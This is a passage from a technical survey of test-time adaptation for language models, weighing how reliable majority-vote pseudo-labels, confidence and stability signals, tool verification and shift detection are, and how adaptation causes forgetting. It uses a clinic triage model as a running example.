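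Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to stop and state an answer rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and adapted the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model to each. Before adaptation, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072, so many of them may have been cut off. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. Finishing within the limit would explain a good part of that gain. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

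### Right rewards from wrong labels

AIME is hard enough that the vote is often wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter maths model, the majority answer was initially correct on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of its outputs. So even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received zero reward.

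The 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose that, of 64 solutions, 10 end in the same wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 50 end in various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer that 10 solutions share. The 50 scattered solutions correctly get zero, so 78% of the rewards are right. But all 10 positive rewards go to wrong solutions, and the 4 right solutions get zero. TTRL normally uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average for the same question, so the update makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

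Lucky hits also require many possible answers. GPQA questions have only three wrong options, so a wrong label will match a larger share of the wrong answers. All six models in the main comparison gained least on GPQA, which fits this account, though the questions also require scientific knowledge that voting can't provide. The clinic's sorting model has only two options, urgent and routine, so if the vote on a message is wrong, every reward for that message is wrong too.

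### Two ways for a vote to fail

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this two-answer case, assuming that the model's samples are independent. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right and m the number of samples, which they take to be odd to avoid ties.

A vote can fail because the model's underlying majority is wrong. With unlimited samples, the more probable answer would always win, and when ρ is below 1/2 that answer is the wrong one. A vote can also depart from the underlying majority by chance, because m samples are too few. Write B = 1 if the underlying majority is wrong and B = 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote differs from the underlying majority. The probability of a wrong label is then

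U = B + (1 − 2B)V

which is V when the underlying majority is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues also bound the chance variation:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, and it shrinks faster the further ρ is from an even split.

If a model is right 60% of the time and we draw five samples, the chance that at least three are right is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so the majority label is correct about 68% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the figure is 32%. The table extends this to more samples.

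| Samples | Correct label when ρ = 0.6 | Correct label when ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

More samples help the first model and hurt the second. When the underlying majority is wrong, a correct label can only come from a chance departure from it, and a larger vote makes such departures rarer. (The bound is quite loose at these sizes. With five samples it allows a V of up to 0.90, when the true value is 0.32.)

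Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If 30% of samples are right and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the label will usually be correct. The label's reliability therefore depends on the top answer's lead over the next one, and the risk of a wrong label is greatest on questions where many samples make the same mistake. Wu, Tan and colleagues find in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

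We can't tell from the votes alone which case applies. Suppose 65 samples split 39 to 26. A model with ρ = 0.6 is exactly as likely to produce 39 right answers and 26 wrong ones as a model with ρ = 0.4 is to produce 39 wrong answers and 26 right ones, so we can't tell the two models apart from the split, even with a million samples. A lopsided vote shows that the model is consistent. To conclude that it is right, we need to know how often its consistent answers are right on questions of this kind, which takes some labelled examples or another outside check. Confidence scores that the model computes about itself have the same limitation.

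### Smaller updates on close votes

Because a wrong majority can't be detected from the votes, Wang and colleagues aim only to limit the damage from chance variation. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of solutions, one to prefer and one to avoid. The preferred solution in each pair ends in the majority answer.

For each pair, a number ν (nu) between 0 and 1 measures how far the model has already moved towards the preferred solution since the round began. Ordinary DPO pushes harder on pairs with a low ν. PC-Dr.DPO also gives each pair a weight proportional to

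ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

where κ (kappa) is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4. If 90% of the samples agreed, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. If only 25% agreed, they are 0.80 and 0.20. On a close vote, training therefore concentrates on the pair that the model has largely accepted, where there is less left to change, and the update tends to be smaller.

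At the start of each round, however, the model hasn't changed yet, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and the weights are equal whatever κ is. The reweighting has an effect only after the round's first gradient step, and that effect may be modest because Wang and colleagues use a very low learning rate.

In tests on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the full PC-Dr.DPO method scored 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500. With a fixed β, the scores were 42.0% and 72.3%. PC-Dr.DPO also replaces the plain count with a score based on how much the previous update raised each solution's probability. With the plain count instead, the scores were 44.6% and 71.4%.

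Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 cases across five models and six benchmarks. Every method collapsed in two of those 24 cases, both on AIME 2025, so 22 is a fairer count. They score the model at the end of training rather than at its best intermediate point, which is the right choice for a method meant to run without labels.

The most striking differences are on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. TTRL cut the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. Some of this difference may come from another part of PC-Dr.DPO, a cache of earlier unanimous answers that guards against forgetting. The fall under TTRL suggests that majority voting is not a safe default, at least for a small model choosing from a short list of options.

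### Agreement without accuracy

Each update on a wrong majority answer makes that answer harder to correct. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, and the vote picks the wrong one. One gradient step of size 1 on the difference between the two answers' logits raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.656. With five samples per vote, the chance that the next label is also wrong rises from 68% to 77%, so the next step will probably raise the wrong answer's probability again.

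Wang and colleagues observed the end of this process on AIME 2025. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 0.8% accuracy, so nearly all its majority answers were wrong. During training, the average share of samples agreeing with the majority rose to nearly one. Nearly all the labels remained wrong, and accuracy fell to zero.

Accuracy fell only slightly because it was already near zero. The rise in agreement is more worrying, because an operator who could see only the votes would have seen the model go from scattered guesses to near-unanimity, which also happens when adaptation succeeds.

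Further voting wouldn't have corrected the model's wrong answer. When all the samples agree, they get the same reward under GRPO, so none scores above or below the average, and DPO has no losing solution to pair with a winning one. The model then stops learning from that question and keeps its wrong answer, much as entropy training stops once one answer has all the probability.

### The disappearance of correct answers

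On most questions a model starts out better than that, and the right answer may appear among its samples for some time before it disappears. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL training to see when this happens.

Lin and colleagues describe three phases. At first, either the right answer or a plausible wrong one can get the majority. Each time the wrong answer gets it, training makes the right one less likely. Eventually the right answer hardly appears among the samples, and the label stops changing. They call the early period, when the right answer can still get the majority, the extinction window.

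The clearest case is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained with TTRL on MATH-500. Among problems that ended badly, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the final third of training. Some of this decline is expected because the problems were chosen for ending badly. Still, the result shows that TTRL can lose answers that the original model's majority got right.

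One proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's majority answer changed. It tends to peak while answers compete and then fall before accuracy visibly drops. On the Llama model, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when the majority settles on the correct answer, so a low value doesn't show whether the majority answer is correct.

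Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that TTRL makes models worse on far more problems than it teaches them to solve. Across three models and two benchmarks, they classify 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as learned, a ratio of 31 to 1. The ratio depends a lot on how they define these categories. A problem counts as degraded if accuracy on it starts at 50% or more and drops by over 20 points. It counts as learned if accuracy starts below 15% and finishes at 50% or higher. A problem that goes from 20% to 95% is classified as "marginal stable".

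The Llama figures are also inconsistent. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded, with an average fall of 63 points, and another 36.4% as always wrong, which means ending below 50%. The group definitions and these averages limit final overall accuracy to about 45% at most, yet Lin and colleagues report that TTRL raised it from 43.9% to 52.1%. Perhaps the reported score comes from an earlier point in training. Wang and colleagues, using their own training set-up, found that the same Llama model still solved about 90% of the MATH-500 problems its majority answer had originally solved. The loss of correct answers is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

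Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard, a modified version of TTRL, to act during the window. It reduces rewards while a problem's label is unstable and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips most updates on problems that were once contested and now have a firm majority. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% with TTRL-Guard for the Llama model, and from 42.3% to 45.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

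The reward for minority answers preserves a correct answer only if the model already generates it fairly often, and it also preserves wrong answers that are equally common. TTRL-Guard slows the feedback loop, which helps when the correct answer would become the majority given more time, but it cannot detect whether that is the case. *MS-TTRL* (2026) states that most methods in this family still depend on how often the model generates each answer, either to choose the label or to estimate confidence in it.

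### Checking answers with a tool

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses code execution to weight the majority vote. A second language model, the verifier, turns each solution's reasoning into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, and the solution passes if the output matches the solution's final answer. Solutions that pass get more than one vote, usually five. The rest of TTRL stays the same.

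In the earlier example, three solutions ended in 12 and two in the right answer, 15. If only one solution passes, and it ends in 15, 15 wins by six votes to three. If a solution ending in 12 also passes by mistake, 12 wins by seven votes to six.

Liao and colleagues compared their method with TTRL on five models and three benchmarks, and it scored higher in all 15 cases. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under TTRL, a difference of one and a half problems out of 30. On MATH-500 the same model scored 74.6%, compared with 73.0% under TTRL, which is well within the variation between runs. The consistent advantage across all 15 cases is more persuasive than any single gain.

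The interpreter accounts for about half of the improvement on AIME. A separate verifier that judged solutions without running code raised the score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running code added another 2.5 points. When the maths model acted as its own verifier, with code, the score reached only 16.7%. The separate verifier scores 1.7% on AIME alone, so it is very unlikely to be supplying the answers. It was trained for programming and may write better checks than the maths model does.

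The interpreter does arithmetic without relying on the model's probabilities. If 39 of 65 solutions make the same multiplication error, the vote favours the wrong answer, but a program that does the multiplication correctly will not reproduce it. The check is much weaker when the model misreads the question, because a program that follows the wrong set-up will return the same wrong answer and the solution will pass.

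The verifier was right about 73% of the time, which isn't very high, since rejecting every solution would be right 80% of the time on problems that a model gets wrong 80% of the time. Liao and colleagues found that discarding all unverified solutions worked less reliably than giving verified ones extra weight. With a very weak verifier, labels became less stable than under plain voting. Letting the adapting model use the interpreter and voting on the results also did worse than TTRL. Liao and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in using the tool, which the vote then reinforced.

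Logic puzzles allow a stronger check. In each puzzle, each of two characters either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from what they say. The verifier translates the puzzle into formal constraints, and a program called Z3 tests whether a solution is consistent with them. There are only four possible answers, so lucky hits are rare. TTRL lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 52.1% to 48.6%, while tool-verified voting raised it to 78.5%. The outside information here includes the conditions a right answer must meet, so the check can reject an answer that every sample agrees on.

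The clinic's sorting model has no such program. If it usually marks a slangy description of a stroke as routine, more votes will only confirm the mistake. The clinic would need a label to correct it, either from a nurse's judgement or from the patient's later hospital record.

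## When an adaptation signal can be trusted

Calling an adaptation signal reliable could mean that the model's answer is probably correct, that updating on the signal will improve target performance, or that the update will leave source performance intact. Each claim needs its own evidence because none implies either of the others.

An update can make a model worse even when every pseudo-label is correct. Suppose the clinic's sorting model gives each message a score and adds a bias, one number shared by all messages, to get the log-odds that the message is urgent. Ten patients ask for repeat prescriptions, and the model correctly gives each request a 2% chance of being urgent. If we use "routine" as the pseudo-label and take one step of size 1 on the bias for each message, the bias falls by about 0.18 in total. This lowers the estimated chance that a stroke patient's message is urgent from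 52% to 48%, so the model now marks it as routine.

An update that improves target performance can damage source performance. Suppose a skin clinic adapts a model to its patients' messages, in which "patch" nearly always means an area of skin, and the model's answers to patients improve. If the clinic's IT desk uses the same model, its questions about software patches may now get answers about skin.

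The first claim is the easiest to test, since it only requires comparing the signal with marked answers. No adaptation has to take place.

### AUROC and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Confidence that carries no information about correctness gives an AUROC of 0.5.

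Calibration concerns the confidence values themselves. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

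A model can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If half of a model's answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.98, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is close to 0.5. A clinic that wants to train on the half of its messages with the highest confidence only needs a good ranking (high AUROC). If it wants to train on everything above 0.95 and expects at most 5% wrong labels, it also needs good calibration (low ECE).

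A model that is well calibrated on the source domain may be poorly calibrated on the target. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems with known answers to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence. The model's expected calibration error was 0.080 on AMC competition problems but 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions of which it answered only 13% correctly. A confidence threshold chosen on the mathematics problems would have accepted many wrong answers to the factual questions.

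### Confident errors

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, measured how a shift affects the ranking. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs of real-world scenes. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.684 on clean photographs to 0.588 after they added heavy random noise. On a sample this size, a signal with no information could reach 0.541 by chance.

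Noise turned 168 right answers into wrong ones. On those questions the wrong option led the right one by 0.258 on average, so a small change probably wouldn't reverse most of them. Piórczyński and colleagues conclude that an objective that increases confidence can only entrench such answers. That is true if each prediction is sharpened separately. But they didn't run entropy minimisation, and training on other questions changes shared parameters, so we can't tell from their measurement whether an update would help.

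A model's confidence may not be a reliable adaptation signal on multiple-choice tests, because the letter A stands for something different in each question. Confidence in A on one question is therefore no evidence about A on the next. An image classifier's output for "dog" means the same thing for every picture, so pictures it confidently labels as dogs can help it with unclear ones.

Confidence does better on short factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with a probe. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. The table gives the AUROC of each on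 TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

These figures are respectable, but they hide a problem with the Qwen model. Many of its answers had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that every sample agreed. Some of those answers were wrong, and no entropy threshold can separate them from the correct answers that also had zero entropy.

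For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. Forty answers have zero entropy, and six of those are wrong. Among the other 60, every right answer has a lower entropy than every wrong one. The AUROC is 0.85, about the same as Qwen's. A clinic that accepts only the zero-entropy answers gets an error rate of 15%. With the best threshold, it also accepts the other 36 right answers, and the error rate falls to 6 in 76, or about 8%. A clinic that needs an error rate of 5% can't reach it with any entropy threshold.

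Phillips and colleagues found a limit of this kind with Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores alone, the error rate fell to 15% only when the model declined to answer nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered the achievable error rate, and across three datasets the combination usually beat entropy alone. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest dataset, a set of medical questions.

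The probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it needs the labels that test-time adaptation is meant to avoid. The experiments also cover only short answers and fairly small models. Still, a clinic with a few hundred marked answers would probably do better to train a probe on them than to rely on entropy alone.

### Opposite rules for choosing what to train on

EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2022 for image classifiers, minimizes entropy only on inputs whose predictions are already fairly certain. The entropy of a prediction must be below 0.4 × ln C for C classes, which is 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes. EATA also skips inputs whose predictions resemble recent ones, to avoid repeating the same update.

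TLM appears to do the reverse. It trains only on questions with a perplexity above e³ (about 20) and gives extra weight to those with the highest perplexity. Hu and colleagues adopted this rule because training on high-perplexity questions contributed more to performance in their preliminary tests.

EATA filters messages by the model's answer, and TLM filters them by the patient's text. A message can therefore pass both filters or neither, as these invented messages to the sorting model show. With two classes, EATA's threshold is 0.28 nats.

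| Message | Perplexity of the text | Probability of "urgent" | EATA | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription, standard wording | 8 | 0.01 | Trains | Skips |
| Stroke described in slang | 60 | 0.03 | Trains | Trains |
| Chest pain in plain words | 12 | 0.55 | Skips | Skips |
| Numbers copied from a medicine box | 400 | 0.40 | Skips | Trains |

EATA would select the stroke message, which is a bad choice because the model is confidently wrong and an entropy step would make it more confident in its wrong answer. TLM would train on the same message without using that answer, and learning the slang might help. But TLM would give the most weight to the numbers from the medicine box, which are hard to predict, and training on them would not improve the model's medical knowledge. Both rules would skip the chest pain message, the only one where a small improvement could easily change the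 outcome.

Training also changes what passes each filter. As TLM lowers the perplexity of incoming questions, fewer of them exceed the threshold of 20, so updates become rarer. Entropy training instead makes predictions more certain, so more of them, including wrong ones, pass EATA's threshold as the model approaches collapse. EATA's check for similar predictions should partly counteract this, because a model that gives every input the same answer produces only similar predictions.

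In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of loss mattered much more than either filter.

### Agreement across rewordings

Niu and colleagues list consistency across altered versions of an input as one of the main types of adaptation signal. For text, the simplest version is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and count how often its answers match. If a model marks four of five rewordings as urgent and one as routine, 6 of the 10 pairs of answers match, for a score of 0.6. This can reveal an answer that depends on incidental phrasing, which repeated sampling from a single wording would miss.

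Rewording doesn't supply missing knowledge. If the model has never seen the new guideline on mild fever, it may well mark every version of such a message as routine and get a perfect score of 1. Rewording can also introduce the error. Suppose the model itself rewrites "one side of my face has gone wonky" as "my face looks odd". The clue that pointed to a stroke is gone, and the rewordings agree because they all lack it.

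The nearest equivalent for images is to classify many random crops of one photograph. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) studies methods that do this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. The methods take 64 crops, keep those with the lowest entropy and average their predictions. Across all test images, entropy ranked correctly classified crops above misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.788.

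Sukumar and Thayasiyam then looked only at images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one crop gave the right answer. These are the cases in which choosing better crops could help, and there the AUROC was 0.503. On these images, selection by entropy got 20.2% right, random selection 17.2%, and a selector that could see the labels 84.0%. (They used half of each image's crops to identify the errors and the other half to measure the ranking, so that the first step wouldn't bias the second.)

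They also tested a measure closer to agreement, which is how central each crop is among the model's representations of all the crops. Its AUROC on the same images was 0.454, so the more central crops were slightly less likely to be right. We should expect something like this when the average prediction is wrong, but these are the images on which an adaptation method needs help.

Ranking crops partly by how much of the photograph they contain improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. The cropping program supplies this measurement, which doesn't depend on the model's output. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned the new ranking rule but left the entropy rule at its published settings, which may account for some of the improvement.

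### Stability under perturbation

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, perturb the model's input more directly. Their method, TASCO, keeps all the model's parameters frozen and learns a prefix, a sequence of 10 or 20 vectors placed before every question. To measure stability, they add small random noise to the prefix K times, usually eight, and have the model write a solution each time. The confidence c_k of solution k is the average log-probability of its tokens, and the instability is the variance

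S = Σ (c_k − c̄)² / (K − 1)

where c̄ is the mean. Four confidences of −0.20, −0.21, −0.19 and −0.20 give a variance of 0.00007, while −0.10, −0.40, −0.15 and −0.35 give 0.022. One version of TASCO trains the prefix to lower the entropy of the solutions plus a multiple of this variance. A cheaper version finds the small change to the prefix that raises the entropy fastest and trains the prefix to keep entropy low even after that change.

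On MATH-500, low variance predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.668 to 0.745 across five models. More stable answers also tend to have higher confidence, so Gu and colleagues compared questions with similar average confidence. For four models, the more stable half was still 8.7 to 30.5 percentage points more accurate. For the fifth, a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was 5.4 points and could have been due to chance.

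Training for stability nevertheless helped that fifth model. Its average over five benchmarks was 22.0% unadapted, 33.9% with a prefix trained only to minimise entropy, and 36.8% with TASCO. So a signal that adds little to predictions of correctness can still improve the update, though several of these scores come from single runs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, minimising entropy alone lowered the average from 26.0% to 25.3%, while TASCO raised it to 29.7%.

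TASCO also shortened solutions by about a quarter, so some of the gain may come from more solutions finishing within the length limit. Gu and colleagues state that stability doesn't by itself imply correctness. For example, a model that learned an outdated drug dose from thousands of documents will probably give that dose under all eight perturbations, with nearly the same confidence each time.

### Training confidence to match the votes

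Zhang, Peng and colleagues' test-time calibration learning (TTCL) uses agreement among a model's solutions to correct its stated confidence. The model writes 32 solutions to each question and states a confidence with each. The target for that confidence is the share of solutions with the same final answer. If 24 solutions give the answer 12 and eight give 15, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. A solution that gives 15 with a stated confidence of 0.90 gets a calibration reward of −(0.90 − 0.25)² = −0.42. This reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and a separate reward for matching the majority answer trains the solution.

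On AIME 2024, this cut the ECE of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.739 to 0.065 and raised its AUROC from 0.652 to 0.856. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. When the researchers trained confidence on the majority label alone, using 1 for matching answers and 0 for the rest, the ECE was 0.595, so the shares evidently carry useful information beyond which answer won.

A model can lower its ECE partly by stating lower confidence on every question. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the same model was right 1.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.912, which TTCL reduced to 0.081. A model that always stated a confidence of 1.4% would have had an even lower ECE. But the AUROC also rose, from 0.481 to 0.731, so the stated confidences became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

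Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove that their calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's vote share and its true probability of being correct. Both objectives lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the bound is trivial once ε reaches 0.5. If all 32 solutions give the answer 12 and the correct answer is 15, the gap on that question is 1, and training pushes the model to state complete confidence in a wrong answer.

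Growing agreement can raise the confidence targets until every solution gives the same wrong answer with a confidence near 1. To counter this feedback loop, the researchers take the targets from a stored record of earlier votes, which moves only 1% of the way towards the new votes after each pass through the questions. After ten passes, the original model's votes still make up about 90% of the record. This slows the loop considerably, but it also preserves the original majority's errors.

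### Betting that the data has changed

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, a method that checks for a distribution shift before adapting. POEM records the entropies of a classifier's predictions on source data. For each new input, it computes u, the share of source entropies lower than the new input's. If there is no shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

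POEM bets against this. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

1 + b(u − 0.5)

where b is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing u. Without a shift, the average factor is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the stream runs. If b = 1 and new inputs keep giving u = 0.9, each one multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and it passes 20 after nine inputs.

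The method then updates the classifier to return its entropies to their source distribution, instead of pushing them towards zero. Bar and colleagues report better accuracy than leading entropy-minimisation methods under shift, and preserved accuracy and calibration without shift. The experiments used image classifiers, though. A language model's entropy also rises when there are more ways to word an answer, so a harmless change in the type of question could look like a shift.

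The bet can also miss a harmful change that doesn't affect the model's entropies, such as the new guideline on mild fever. The wealth stays low even though the model gets messages about mild fever wrong every day.

Restoring a statistic to its source value doesn't necessarily restore the right answers. Piórczyński and colleagues shifted and rescaled a model's internal activations on damaged photographs to match their average and spread on clean ones. A simple classifier that identified the type of scene from one averaged vector per photograph improved from 57.6% to 84.0% accuracy, averaged over three models. But the language model's accuracy on questions about the photographs didn't recover at all when they applied the same kind of correction to every part of the image it reads.

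### Objectives, filters, step sizes and stopping rules

The harm a misleading signal can do depends on how the method uses it. If entropy is the objective, each update lowers it, and low entropy soon becomes poor evidence that an answer is right. When entropy is used only to select training inputs, a mistake means including a bad example or leaving out a good one, and another loss determines the direction of the update. EATA uses entropy for both purposes, so its filter and objective tend to fail on the same confident errors.

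Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the two uses of entropy separately on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Choosing crops by their entropy scores accounted for 18.9 percentage points of accuracy. The gradient step that lowered the entropy of the average prediction changed accuracy by −0.03 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Entropy was useful for discarding bad crops, even though it couldn't find the right ones on the hardest images.

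A signal can also scale the size of an update. When Piórczyński and colleagues applied their activation correction at full strength throughout the image encoder, the Qwen model lost an average of 1.7 points across 15 kinds of damage. When they scaled the correction in each layer by how far that layer's activations had drifted from the clean ones, the model gained 1.1 points. They attribute the improvement mostly to switching the correction off where it did harm. The scaled version was safer, but it recovered little of the 12.3 points by which the damage had lowered the model's score.

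It is harder to use the model's own signals to decide when to stop adapting, because they often keep improving after accuracy has peaked, as happened when Gao and colleagues trained on a single mathematics problem. A clinic could instead have a nurse label 100 recent messages and stop when accuracy on them falls. With 100 labels, a drop from 90% to 87% could easily be chance, so this check would catch only fairly large failures.

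Whatever its role in the update, a signal measured only on target inputs can't show whether adaptation has hurt source performance. The skin clinic's patients don't ask about software, so neither the entropy of the model's replies to them nor the agreement among its samples shows whether the IT desk is getting worse answers.

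## How adaptation damages what the model already knew

The usual explanation for losses like the IT desk's at the skin clinic is interference, where learning one task changes parameters that another task depends on. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting and have studied them in neural networks since at least 1989.

### The argument for interference

The argument has four premises:

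1. Source and target tasks share parameters. The same weight matrices process a question about a rash and a question about a software patch.
2. The adaptation objective leaves out source performance. The loss depends only on the patients' messages, so it stays the same if the answers about software get worse.
3. Each update moves the shared parameters.
4. These movements add up over a stream of updates.

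The first premise is hard to dispute, and Hu and colleagues rely on it in their case for TLM, which assumes that the parameters used to predict a question also influence the answer. If shared parameters let training on medical questions improve medical answers, the same training can also change answers about software.

Whether the other premises hold depends on the method. The second holds for Tent and TLM. It doesn't hold for Synapse Consolidation (SyCo), the method that Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained on eight language tasks, because its loss includes labelled source examples. The fourth fails when the model is reset after every prompt, as in Xu and colleagues' protocol.

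Even if all four premises hold, source performance doesn't have to get worse, because a change to a shared parameter can help both tasks. For example, learning to read patients' misspellings might help the model read misspelled requests to the IT desk. To see when a change does harm, we need to calculate its effect on the source loss.

### Gradient conflict and curvature

Let S(θ) be the source loss, such as the model's average loss on software questions. If adaptation changes the parameters by δ (delta), a second-order Taylor expansion gives

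S(θ + δ) ≈ S(θ) + g_S · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g_S is the gradient of the source loss. H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. A gradient step on the target loss has δ = −η g_T, where g_T is the target gradient, so it changes the source loss by about

−η (g_S · g_T) + ½ η² g_Tᵀ H g_T

The g_S · g_T term measures gradient conflict. The source loss rises when the product is negative and falls when it is positive. Hu and colleagues measured a product of this kind between specialist questions and the answers to them, but not between those questions and source tasks, so their result of 98.75% is not evidence about forgetting.

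The term with H is the change in source loss due to curvature. It shrinks with η², so the conflict term usually outweighs it when the step is small enough. But at a minimum of the source loss, g_S is zero, so the conflict term vanishes whatever the target gradient is, and only the curvature term remains. That term can't be negative there, because no small step from a minimum can lower the loss. Any small step therefore raises the source loss unless the loss is flat in that direction.

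For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its source loss is

S = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

Training has brought both parameters, a and b, to zero, where the loss is lowest. Moving a by 0.3 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.09 = 0.45. Moving b by the same distance raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0045, a hundredth as much. Parameter b would have to move by 3 to raise the loss by 0.45.

Suppose training stopped slightly early, with a at 0.1 and a source loss of 0.05. The source gradient for a is 1, so a small decrease in a would reduce the source loss. If an update lowers a by 0.3, the conflict term contributes −0.30 and the curvature term +0.45, so the source loss rises to 0.20. Lowering a initially reduces both the source and target losses, but this step goes too far past the source minimum.

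Language models are probably more like this second case. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and later stages, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, move the parameters away from where earlier stages left them. The source domain also contains many tasks, and the parameters that minimise their average loss won't usually minimise the loss on any one of them. Adaptation can therefore improve some old skills while it damages others.

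### How small updates add up

Suppose a stream of patients' messages moves *a* from zero in ten steps of 0.03, all in the same direction. The damage is 0.0045 after the first step. After all ten, *a* is 0.3 and the damage is 0.45, a hundred times as large. If each step instead went up or down at random, the expected damage after ten steps would be 0.045. With a reset after every message, the damage would never exceed 0.0045.

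Messages from one clinic share much of their vocabulary and style, so the updates they produce probably point in similar directions more often than random updates would. Adapting to a single domain could therefore damage what the model already knew faster than the same number of random updates would, at least until the model fits the domain and its gradients shrink.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the damage accumulates. Their full method lets only a tenth of its low-rank components change. When they let all the components change, accuracy on altered inputs from the eight source tasks rose at first, then fell as adaptation continued, ending at 82.75%, compared with 85.37% for the full method. These inputs are close to source data, so the decline may well reflect lost source knowledge. It could also come from the model reinforcing its own mistakes on the new inputs, and the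 experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Few parameters can do a lot of damage

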